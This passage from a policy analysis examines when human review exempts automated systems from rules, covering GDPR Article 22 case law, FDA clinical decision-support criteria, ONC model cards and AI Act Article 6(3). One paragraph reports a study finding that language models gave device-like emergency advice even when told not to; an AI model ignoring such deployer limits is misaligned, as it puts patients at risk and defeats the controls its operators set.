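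The Uber judgment is the most useful of these for anyone who designs a review screen, because Uber lost for lack of evidence. The drivers could not have known what happened inside the risk team, so Uber needed to show that its employees had done more than confirm what the software reported. It might have helped to have a record of what the agent opened, which explanation the agent considered and why the agent rejected it. A log entry reading "reviewed by agent" would not have helped much.

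Under a similar standard that Mike draws from decisions across several countries, human review fails if reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to deviate from it. The need for criteria is easy to overlook, but the power to overrule a score is of little use to staff who don't know what the score means or when to distrust it.

### The 2026 Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and automatically suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings.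 It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this.

Uber disputes much of the Dutch regulator's decision and has appealed. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. It also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR so far, but large fines often shrink on appeal.

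The fine gives little guidance on how thorough a review has to be. According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority treated the deactivations as automated because no human was involved at all. Its finding about temporary suspensions does affect product design, though. Many fraud tools block an account first and send the case to a person afterwards, which a vendor might describe as human review. On the Dutch authority's view, the block is itself a decision with significant effects, since the driver can't earn anything through Uber while it lasts. Even if a reviewer lifts it two days later, the block was an automated decision and was unlawful from the start unless an exception covered it.

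### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

In the Uber cases, one company both ran the software and decided what happened to the driver. In lending, different companies often fill these two roles. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts by comparing each person with a group of others who have similar characteristics and whose behaviour is known. It sells these scores to banks and other businesses.

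A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

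The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice examined each of the three conditions and, in December 2023, answered yes.

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", and its preamble uses the word broadly enough to include a "measure" that affects someone. Calculating a person's creditworthiness can therefore be a decision.
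2. Software produces the score without human involvement, and all parties agreed that this was profiling, the GDPR's term for automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics.
3. The score significantly affects the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

The Court reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not explain it, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. OQ would therefore be unable to enforce the right to an explanation against either company. Companies could also avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

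SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless an exception applied. A German statute on credit scoring might have supplied one, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the statute was compatible with Article 22, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The Court relied on the finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals, and its judgment does not describe how the bank's employees reviewed OQ's application. The Court was testing whether the decision depended on the score, which differs from the WP251 test. A careful loan officer will agree with a very accurate score nearly every time, so her bank would have to show that she had her own reasons for refusing and would have lent the money if the file had supported it.

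### How a customer's behaviour can catch the vendor

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score vendor's legal position depends on how its customers use the score. In a hypothetical case, two banks buy the same score. The first refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who fall below the threshold. The second asks its applicants below the threshold for payslips and a rent history, and refuses 60 of every 100. The vendor is probably making automated decisions about the first bank's applicants, but probably not about the second's.

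A contract clause telling customers not to rely on the score alone is easy to add but does not protect the vendor very well. SCHUFA's own statement that its customers made the decisions did not help it, and the company has since redesigned its score. It would be more useful for the vendor to ask customers how often they depart from the score, and to follow up if the answer is "almost never".

The judgment doesn't apply to every vendor. SCHUFA was a controller because it held its own data on millions of people and calculated the scores for its own business. A company that hosts a ranking tool and processes applications only on the employer's instructions is usually a processor, which under the GDPR acts on the controller's behalf. Any breach of Article 22 is then the employer's, but the employer will need review features and explanations that only the vendor can build. A vendor that pools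 data from many employers to produce its own ratings of candidates looks much more like SCHUFA.

Courts have applied the reasoning outside lending too. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered AMAS, a system that estimated how likely jobseekers were to find work. Counsellors at the public employment service had the final say on what support each person received. The court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if the counsellors relied heavily on it, and sent the case back to examine more closely how they used it.

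In a survey of national decisions that includes AMAS and cases on the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho, Mike proposes a way to decide when an intermediate output is serious enough to fall under Article 22. He would exclude a delivery app's decision to offer one order to a different courier, because the courier who misses out loses little. If the app lowers her standing so that she gets worse shifts for the next three months, he would apply the article, because her access to work has changed. He also argues that a series of small automated steps can add up to a significant decision even if no single step would qualify.

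The Foodinho case shows the kind of system he has in mind. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the company €2.6 million, partly because it scored couriers automatically and gave them no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest the result. Considering cumulative effects is sensible, since a courier experiences the total. But a vendor would find this hard to do in advance, because no individual step would trigger a review and somebody would have to decide how many lost shifts are too many. The Court of Justice has not adopted the cumulative approach as a general rule.

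### What the person must be told

A person can't contest a refusal very well without knowing the reason for it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions, and the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it insufficient.

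The agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be informative. The Spanish regulator recommends a similar counterfactual explanation for AI Act systems. If a company believes that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

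Regulators have fined companies for vague or inadequate explanations of credit decisions. In March 2022 Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna, a bank and payments company. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used for credit decisions, such as contact details and financial information, but did not explain which circumstances would lead to a refusal. According to Mike's description of the decision, a company must disclose the circumstances that invariably lead to rejection. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give adequate reasons to customers with good credit ratings who asked why their credit card applications had been automatically rejected.

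These duties apply to solely automated decisions. If a bank persuades a court that its loan officers take a meaningful part in the decision, the applicant may lose the right to contest it and the strongest claim to an explanation. National courts disagree about how far the duty to explain extends beyond Article 22 decisions, according to a study by Metikoš and Ausloos that Mike discusses.

### The product features that follow

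Article 22 does not require any particular interface feature, but banks that want to follow WP251 and these judgments will ask their software vendors for roughly the same things.

A lender's software needs a manual-review queue if people are to make the decisions. The queue has to hold each case before anything happens to the applicant, whereas a fraud tool may block an account before anyone reviews it. The queue also has to include every case that needs a human decision. Suppose the software approves everyone who scores above 60, refuses everyone below 40, and sends the rest to a loan officer. Only the middle group gets a human decision. Applicants below 40 are refused automatically, even if the bank has a team reviewing other cases.

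The loan officer then needs access to the full file, because a screen with a score, a name and two buttons can't support a review of all the relevant data. The officer should be able to open the payslips, the payment history and whatever the applicant wrote, including documents that the software could not read. A design that puts the file one click away is probably formally adequate, but the bank can find out whether officers open the file only if the product records it.

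Reason codes are short standard labels for the factors behind a result, such as "two missed payments in the past twelve months". They give the officer something to check, and the bank can use them to explain a refusal. A code such as "score below threshold" only repeats the outcome. Codes also have to reflect how the model reached the result, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of what the company actually applied. A plausible reason chosen from a menu afterwards would not meet that requirement.

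The last item is a way to contest the decision, which the bank needs if it automates under the contract or consent exception. The applicant should be able to add information, such as a letter showing that a missed payment was the creditor's mistake. The case must then go to someone who can reverse the refusal, and WP251 says this person should assess all the relevant data, including anything she added. A form that only reruns the same model on the corrected data would give her another automated decision. If the reviewer agrees that the payment was not missed, the record behind the score should also be corrected, or the next lender will refuse her for the same reason.

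These designs take very different amounts of staff time. Take a lender that refuses 4,000 applicants a month, again with invented figures. Reviewing each case for five minutes before refusal takes about 333 hours. If the lender automates the refusals and 2% of the applicants contest them, reviewing those 80 cases takes only 40 hours, even at half an hour each. Those 80 people may get a better review than any of the 4,000 would have had, but the other 3,920 get none, and some of them will have been refused by mistake without realising it. The narrow reading of "necessary" in the contract exception is the main thing that stops lenders from choosing the second design more often.

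### Where reform stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax that reading as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal is separate from the AI amendments already in force, which delayed the high-risk duties. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the change would allow solely automated decisions for performing a contract even if a human alternative exists. A bank could then automate its loan refusals even if it had loan officers who could make those decisions.

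There is a reasonable case for relaxing the necessity test in the GDPR's exception for contract decisions. A human could in theory make almost any of these decisions, so under a strict test the exception almost never applies, and companies respond by adding a person who only clicks to confirm the result. An openly automated decision with a good appeal might serve applicants better than a review that exists only to satisfy the law. But protection would then depend on people contesting decisions, and most people who receive a refusal don't. The lender would also lose its main legal reason to have anyone look at a file beforehand.

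The first compromise draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, came in February 2026 and appeared to remove the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations that welcomed the removal. A revised draft in May contained a recital, or explanatory passage, that restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, along with the exceptions to that right, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

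The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) covers AI training, cookies, security incident reporting and the definition of personal data, but does not mention Article 22. The Council may have left Article 22 unchanged, but the omission doesn't confirm this, so a vendor planning around the outcome would need to check the document itself.

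Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, citing the German news site Netzpolitik, expects one in February 2027 and warns that every line could still change before the institutions agree. Until then, the existing Article 22 and the case law on it remain in force.

### The United Kingdom and platform work

The UK's looser rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. That factor recalls SCHUFA, because a reviewer who relies heavily on a score has a weaker claim to have been involved. The Act sets no minimum for what a reviewer must do,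 but it lets the government make regulations saying that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful. A minister could therefore decide by regulation what the Amsterdam court had to decide from evidence. The safeguards include information about the decision and the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

EU law has moved in the opposite direction for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. There is no exception for consent or contractual necessity, so a platform could not use either to defend automatic suspensions for fraud. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the competence, training and authority to override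 decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Workers can demand an explanation of decisions that an automated system took or supported, and can ask for a review of the more serious ones, with a written reply due within two weeks. Because supported decisions are covered, a platform that adds a human reviewer still owes the worker an explanation, whereas adding one can take a decision outside Article 22.

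## What must clinical software show under the FDA's independent-review criterion?

A US vendor can keep clinical software out of medical-device regulation partly by letting health professionals check the basis of its recommendations. The test depends on what the developer intends the software to do, so the exemption can apply even if a doctor accepts a recommendation without checking its basis. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a court examines how an organisation reached a decision about a particular person.

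The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA had long regulated software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. The Act removed some of that software from the legal definition of a device, including software that supports clinical decisions and meets four criteria.

### The four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The developer must intend the software to meet all four:

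1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or sensors, or patterns in such signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, clinical guidelines or published studies.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

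Software that measures a tumour on a scan fails Criterion 1, while software that works from the radiologist's written report can pass. A single blood-glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. Software that advises patients or their carers fails Criterion 3, however clearly it shows the basis for its advice.

If a software function meets all four criteria, the FDA doesn't regulate it as a device. The vendor doesn't need FDA clearance or approval before selling the software, doesn't have to tell the FDA that it exists, and has no duty under device law to report injuries afterwards. Vendors normally judge for themselves whether a function meets the criteria, but they can ask the FDA if they are unsure.

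The exemption applies to each software function separately, so one hospital product may contain an exempt drug-interaction checker and a regulated stroke alarm. After a comment period, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can also regulate an exempt function by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The first three criteria depend mainly on the software's data, output and users. Only Criterion 4 concerns how much of the basis for a recommendation the user can see, so that criterion creates the demand for review features.

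### From recommendations to screen elements

The FDA makes four recommendations for satisfying Criterion 4, though a vendor may use another method that also enables independent review. One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatment options for end-stage renal disease (permanent kidney failure), based on practice guidelines and the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's medical record. The last column below gives invented screen and label elements for this software.

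| The FDA recommends providing | In the kidney example | Possible element |
|---|---|---|
| The intended use, user and patients | The use is not urgent, and the user has the time and training to understand the guidelines | A line above the list: "For kidney specialists planning long-term treatment of adults. Not for emergencies." |
| The required inputs, how to obtain them, and the data quality needed | The software identifies its inputs and sets quality requirements for data from the record | A panel with every value used, its date and its source |
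| A plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm | The software names the guidelines, which describe their own development and the studies behind them | An "About" page with the guideline's edition, a link to it and a summary of the validation |
| Relevant information about this patient, including what is unknown | The software shows how the patient matches the criteria for each option, and whether an expected input was missing | Ticks and crosses beside each option, and a notice: "No potassium result in the past 30 days" |

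The last row is the most useful for a particular patient. If the software suggests a transplant without data on a recent cancer diagnosis, a notice that the cancer history is missing prompts the specialist to check for it. The last row is also the only item the FDA expects in the software's output. The other three can go in the labelling, which includes the manual, so a vendor could put most of the list in a PDF that the specialist may never open.

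The account of the algorithm covers the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. A doctor should be able to tell whether the data included patients like hers, and whether performance was untested or very uneven in some groups. This is fairly easy with the kidney software because it applies published criteria that a specialist can look up. A vendor whose model learned its own rules from hospital records has no published guideline to cite. The FDA wants a plain-language explanation even for complex or proprietary software, so a vendor can't simply withhold the basis as a trade secret, as SCHUFA did.

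The FDA's examples of software that fails the criterion also include a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using a model that its developer trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its use is not urgent, and its label identifies the purpose, users and patients. It fails because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, whether the developer used separate data for building and validating the model, or which variables drove the recommendation.

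Two other examples show that passing can depend on what the software displays. One tool ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression treatments, both using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool passes because it explains how the developer selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each, points to the ones that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression tool fails because it doesn't provide the full reports, the closest matches or the warnings. Its vendor could probably take it out of device regulation by adding those elements, which would give doctors more to check but leave the recommendations and their accuracy unchanged.

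### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA issued its earlier final guidance in September 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the US Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions not in the statute and held back useful software. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026, then reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria did not change, because only Congress can amend them.

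In *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, Danzis and Dworkin (2026) consider the treatment of single recommendations the most consequential revision in the FDA's 2026 guidance. The FDA reads Criterion 3 as covering software that offers options, so software that names only one antibiotic fails it. In 2022, that made the software a regulated device. The software still fails the criterion, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency's examples include a tool that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

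The change is reasonable because a vendor that had to offer a list could pad it with two antibiotics that no competent doctor would choose, giving doctors more to read but no more real choices. But this policy, known as enforcement discretion, gives a vendor less security than the statutory exemption, because the software is still legally a device and the FDA could reverse the policy by revising the guidance again. The vendor is also the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate.

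Criterion 4 matters more when software gives a single recommendation, because the doctor only has to accept it rather than choose among several options. In several of its examples, the FDA describes output that a professional should review, revise and finalise. A "Finalise" button would be easy to build, but the doctor also needs enough information to recognise when the suggestion is wrong.

The other main change is that the FDA now considers urgency only under Criterion 4, when judging whether the professional has time to review the basis for a recommendation. In 2022 it considered whether a decision was time-critical under Criterion 3. The agency now also recommends putting the details that matter most for the decision first, to avoid information overload. Its advice on what to show is otherwise much the same.

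### Why urgent uses fail

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device even if its screen shows every input and study. The agency illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar functions. Those on the left produce a single output, so they qualify for enforcement discretion if they meet the other criteria.

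| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The function remains under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
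| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The two cardiovascular tools could use the same data and display the same explanation, but a doctor using the 24-hour score may have to act before reading any of the explanation. A doctor using the long-term score has time to look up how the software weights smoking and can discuss the result with the patient the following week.

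The FDA sets no fixed number of hours for deciding when software is time-critical. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an FDA town hall held in March, records the agency's Aneesh Deoras explaining that a prediction of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail the criterion. Use in acute or intensive care doesn't decide the question by itself either, and an alert can qualify if the professional has enough time to consider its basis. Yet the FDA treats a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, although that sounds less urgent than sepsis. Vendors of borderline products will have to estimate how much time clinicians have to review the output.

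An urgent tool that fails the criterion goes to the FDA for examination, rather than being banned, because the doctor has no time to examine it. This is sensible, but it addresses urgency and not workload. A family doctor who sees 25 patients a day may have no more time to read about a long-term risk score than an emergency doctor has to read about an alarm. In the kidney example, the FDA accepts a specialist who "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but it does not require the vendor to find out whether specialists have that time.

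The FDA also considers the software's level of automation because of automation bias, which increases when people must act quickly. It cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings for the link with urgency. The FDA doesn't define levels of automation or say which would fail. Suppose one version of the kidney software lists treatments, a second fills in the order for the top one, and a third sends the order unless the specialist cancels it within ten minutes. All three could show the same explanation, but the third lets the treatment go ahead even if the specialist never looks at the screen, so its vendor would struggle to argue that the specialist was relying on independent judgment.

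### A test of intention

The main weakness of Criterion 4 is that the developer only has to *intend* the software to *enable* review. If a hospital's specialists opened the kidney software's guideline page in 3 of 1,000 cases, the software would probably still meet the criterion, because the page is clear and anyone who wants to read it can. In the SCHUFA case, the way lenders used a score helped turn the score itself into a regulated decision, but a hospital's habits don't have the same effect on its software vendor under Criterion 4.

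The vendor's own conduct matters more, because under the FDA's general rules a product's design and its seller's claims can be evidence of its intended use. An advertisement promising that doctors can "accept in one click without opening the chart" would undermine the vendor's claim that it meant them to review anything. But a more cautious vendor can sell the same one-click screen with a label about professional judgment, and Criterion 4 doesn't require the vendor to find out how customers use the screen.

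Usability testing could narrow this gap, but the FDA says only that developers may need it "in some cases" to evaluate whether they meet the criterion. When asked at the town hall what kind of testing would be adequate, Deoras replied that the FDA had no specific recommendations, but might request information on usability testing if there was a question about whether a function met Criterion 4. Vendors therefore have a reason to keep some test results on file, but the FDA has not set a passing score. They could ask ten doctors whether the explanation is easy to find, or give the doctors ten wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. The second test would reveal far more about how well doctors review recommendations, but the FDA doesn't routinely ask for either.

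The usual reply is that the FDA regulates products, not medical practice. *FDA CDS Guidance*, from the trade association Wireless Life Sciences (2026), notes that the guidance does not regulate clinical practice. Doctors answer to licensing boards and, if they are negligent, to courts. A software company can't force them to read a guideline. Congress also based the test on the software's intended purpose, and the FDA can't use guidance to replace it with a test of how doctors behave.

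This is a good answer to anyone who wants the FDA to monitor consultations, but it doesn't explain the weak position on testing. The product partly determines whether typical specialists can spot a wrong recommendation on a given screen in the time they normally have. The FDA already expects makers of some devices, such as infusion pumps, to test how people use them. It has less power over exempt software, which isn't a device and so isn't subject to device requirements. It could still advise vendors that it will doubt their claim to be exempt if they haven't done such a test.

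### Does a language model that cites papers qualify?

A doctor can describe a patient to a language model and receive a recommendation with links to medical papers. Deoras said that software built on a language model "may meet" Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation. This leaves unclear how much citations count toward meeting the criterion.

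"Basis" can mean either the evidence for a recommendation or the process that produced it. In the kidney example, the guideline is both, because the software applies the guideline's criteria to the patient. With a language model, the two can differ. The model may generate an answer from patterns in its training data and then use a search tool to find a paper with the same conclusion. That paper may be good evidence for the answer even though it played no part in producing it.

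A vendor could argue that this doesn't matter, because a doctor who consults a colleague can't see how the colleague's brain works either and relies on reasons that both can check. If the paper is sound and its patients resemble the doctor's patient, the doctor has good grounds for the treatment however the model came up with it. The statute requires an opportunity to review the basis of a recommendation, and "basis" doesn't obviously mean the model's internal calculations.

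The FDA expects more than supporting evidence. It says that seeing clearly how the software applied its logic to a patient helps a professional understand the basis for its recommendation, and that the inputs should not omit material information. A citation can't show what the model overlooked. For example, if the model recommends a drug and cites a favourable trial, but misses a later trial with worse results and an allergy noted years ago in the patient's record, the doctor could check every link and find nothing wrong.

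The FDA's cancer and depression examples are useful for judging products built on language models, though neither mentions them. A product that listed only paper titles under its answer would resemble the depression tool, which fails the criterion. A stronger product would give access to the full papers, show how it searched for them, and compare each study's patients with the doctor's own patient. It would also list the facts it took from the patient's record and the ones it couldn't find. The doctor could then judge the treatment recommendation independently, even without knowing how the model arrived at it.

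The vendor would still need to describe how the algorithm was developed and validated. That is difficult if another company trained the underlying model on a huge amount of text and disclosed little about it. The vendor's most practical option is probably to test the finished product on realistic cases and publish the results for different patient groups. A language model that only cites papers therefore shouldn't qualify, though a product built around one might.

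Keeping such a product within its intended use is a separate problem, because the same chat box accepts questions about cholesterol and about a patient who has just collapsed. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found that two popular models could readily be induced to give decision support that the FDA would regulate as a device, across a range of scenarios. *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, published by Penn LDI, the research institute where Weissman is a senior fellow, adds that the models did so even when told not to, and most often in simulated emergencies.

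These were simulated cases, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. But the result shows a problem with judging software by its intended use. A developer can label a model "not for emergencies", and the model may still answer a doctor's question about one. The doctor would then get the answer in a situation where the FDA assumes nobody has time to review it.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

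The FDA has begun to consider how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. It published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to its FDA web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

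The FDA's discussion paper includes a scale of automation, which the guidance on decision support lacks. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the scale as running from information that doesn't direct the user, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. A second scale measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't make clear how the grid formed by these two scales relates to the existing low-, moderate- and high-risk device classes.

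In the paper, the FDA asks whether AI agents, which independently carry out several steps and use other software, need extra evaluation because they leave fewer opportunities for a person to check. It also asks about a file in which the developer of a general model could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Companies that build devices on the model could then refer to the file in their own applications. The file would help the FDA evaluate a device, but it wouldn't help a doctor review a recommendation, because the doctor would never see it.

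Software that gives patients recommendations about a disease can't use the decision-support exemption, however many sources it cites, because Criterion 3 requires the user to be a health professional. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health, a health chatbot for the public, as a medical device.

### Source attributes in health records

A separate federal rule requires vendors to disclose much of the information that the FDA recommends under Criterion 4. It applies to electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), and hospitals need certified software for certain Medicare programmes. The rule, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires certified software to support a set of "source attributes" for its decision-support tools.

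Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a score for the risk of readmission, has had to make 31 of these attributes available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer validated and plans to monitor it. People often call this set of attributes an AI model card. Developers must also apply risk management to these tools.

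The rule remains in force only until 28 December 2026. ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October that removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duty. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from Congress's audit office, confirms the December date for most of HTI-5. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes 14 and still abolishes the model cards, as proposed.

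ONC cited the cost of compliance and clinicians' rare use of the cards while treating patients. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, and that these teams could use a card to question a vendor before purchase and check the vendor's promises later.

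The two agencies' positions are hard to reconcile. The FDA leaves some software unregulated partly because clinicians can review its basis, but ONC is dropping a duty to disclose much of that basis, partly because clinicians don't read it and partly because it regards safety as the FDA's job. ONC's finding that clinicians don't read model cards is a reason to doubt that background information in a manual or on an "About" page leads to much review. Model cards describe a tool in general, though, and a doctor who ignores them might still notice a warning that a particular patient's potassium result is missing.

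After 28 December, hospitals that want the same information will have to ask for it in their contracts. A vendor that removes a tool's intended use, training data and validation results could weaken its claim that the product isn't a medical device, because these items appear in the FDA's recommendations for Criterion 4 as well as on the model card.

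## When does adding a human reviewer take a product outside a rule?

Article 22 of the GDPR and the FDA's Criterion 4 both work as human-review exemptions. Similar exemptions appear in four other rules, which cover high-risk classification under the AI Act, labels on AI-written text, hiring tools in New York City, and automated decisions in California. Each of the four defines the human role differently, and under all of them the company first decides for itself whether it qualifies.

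### Article 6(3): listed systems that are not high-risk

An AI system intended for recruitment, credit scoring or another use listed in Annex III of the AI Act is normally high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a vendor can classify it as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a product outside a rule. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement can't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether the system falls within the high-risk list. It matters only as evidence that the system performs one of four limited kinds of task. One kind is enough, but the Commission wants each interpreted narrowly. The examples below are based on its guidelines.

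| Condition | Probably qualifies | Probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting university applications by the level of study | Ranking them, or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing completed benefit checks to find inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
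| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that a benefits official may need | Recommending whether to grant the benefit |

Only the condition on patterns mentions a reviewer. The vendor must not mean the system to replace or influence a person's completed assessment "without proper human review". Suppose a teacher marks 120 essays, and software flags one that received 15 points fewer than similar essays did in earlier years. The Commission says proper review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and must consider both the system's result and what the person originally considered. The teacher would therefore have to reread the essay before changing the mark. The software must also give her information about the discrepancy, because she couldn't tell from a flag alone why the essay was flagged. A button reading "change to 68" would probably not meet the condition, because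 the system may compare assessments but not propose new ones.

This description of review demands more than Article 14, which requires only that people be able to intervene. But the condition depends on what the vendor intends, and the vendor isn't at the school when the teacher sees the flag. Still, the European Commission doesn't let a vendor rely on a line in its terms of service excluding high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote those uses.

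None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people, for instance by predicting their reliability or performance at work. A tool that scores job applicants does this, so it remains high-risk however many recruiters check its output. The exclusion can also apply to software that monitors the reviewers. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. It might otherwise have qualified as pattern detection, but it loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters. A feature that helps employers find careless reviewers could lose the exemption for the same reason, depending on how the vendor designs it.

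A vendor also can't avoid the rule by dividing a product into components. The Commission treats components as a single system if their combined output materially influences individual decisions. A résumé reader that only converts files into text might fall outside the rule by itself, but not as the first stage of a ranking tool.

A vendor that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on sale, and must register itself and the system in an EU database. The EU's 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both duties but shortened the database entry. Vendors no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the member states where they offer the system. They must still name the condition they rely on, so the public could learn that a vendor considers its product "preparatory" but not why. For police, migration and border systems, the amended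 text reproduced by Osborne Clarke puts the entry in a non-public section and omits the condition.

National market surveillance authorities, which supervise products on sale, can request the full assessment. The amendment's preamble justifies the shorter entry as more proportionate for systems that pose little risk. That is reasonable if the vendor has classified the system correctly, but the omitted summary of grounds was the part that would have helped an outsider notice a mistake. A two-sentence explanation was also a small burden for a company that had to write the full assessment anyway.

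The Commission's guidelines are non-binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Article 50(4): AI-written text that somebody has reviewed

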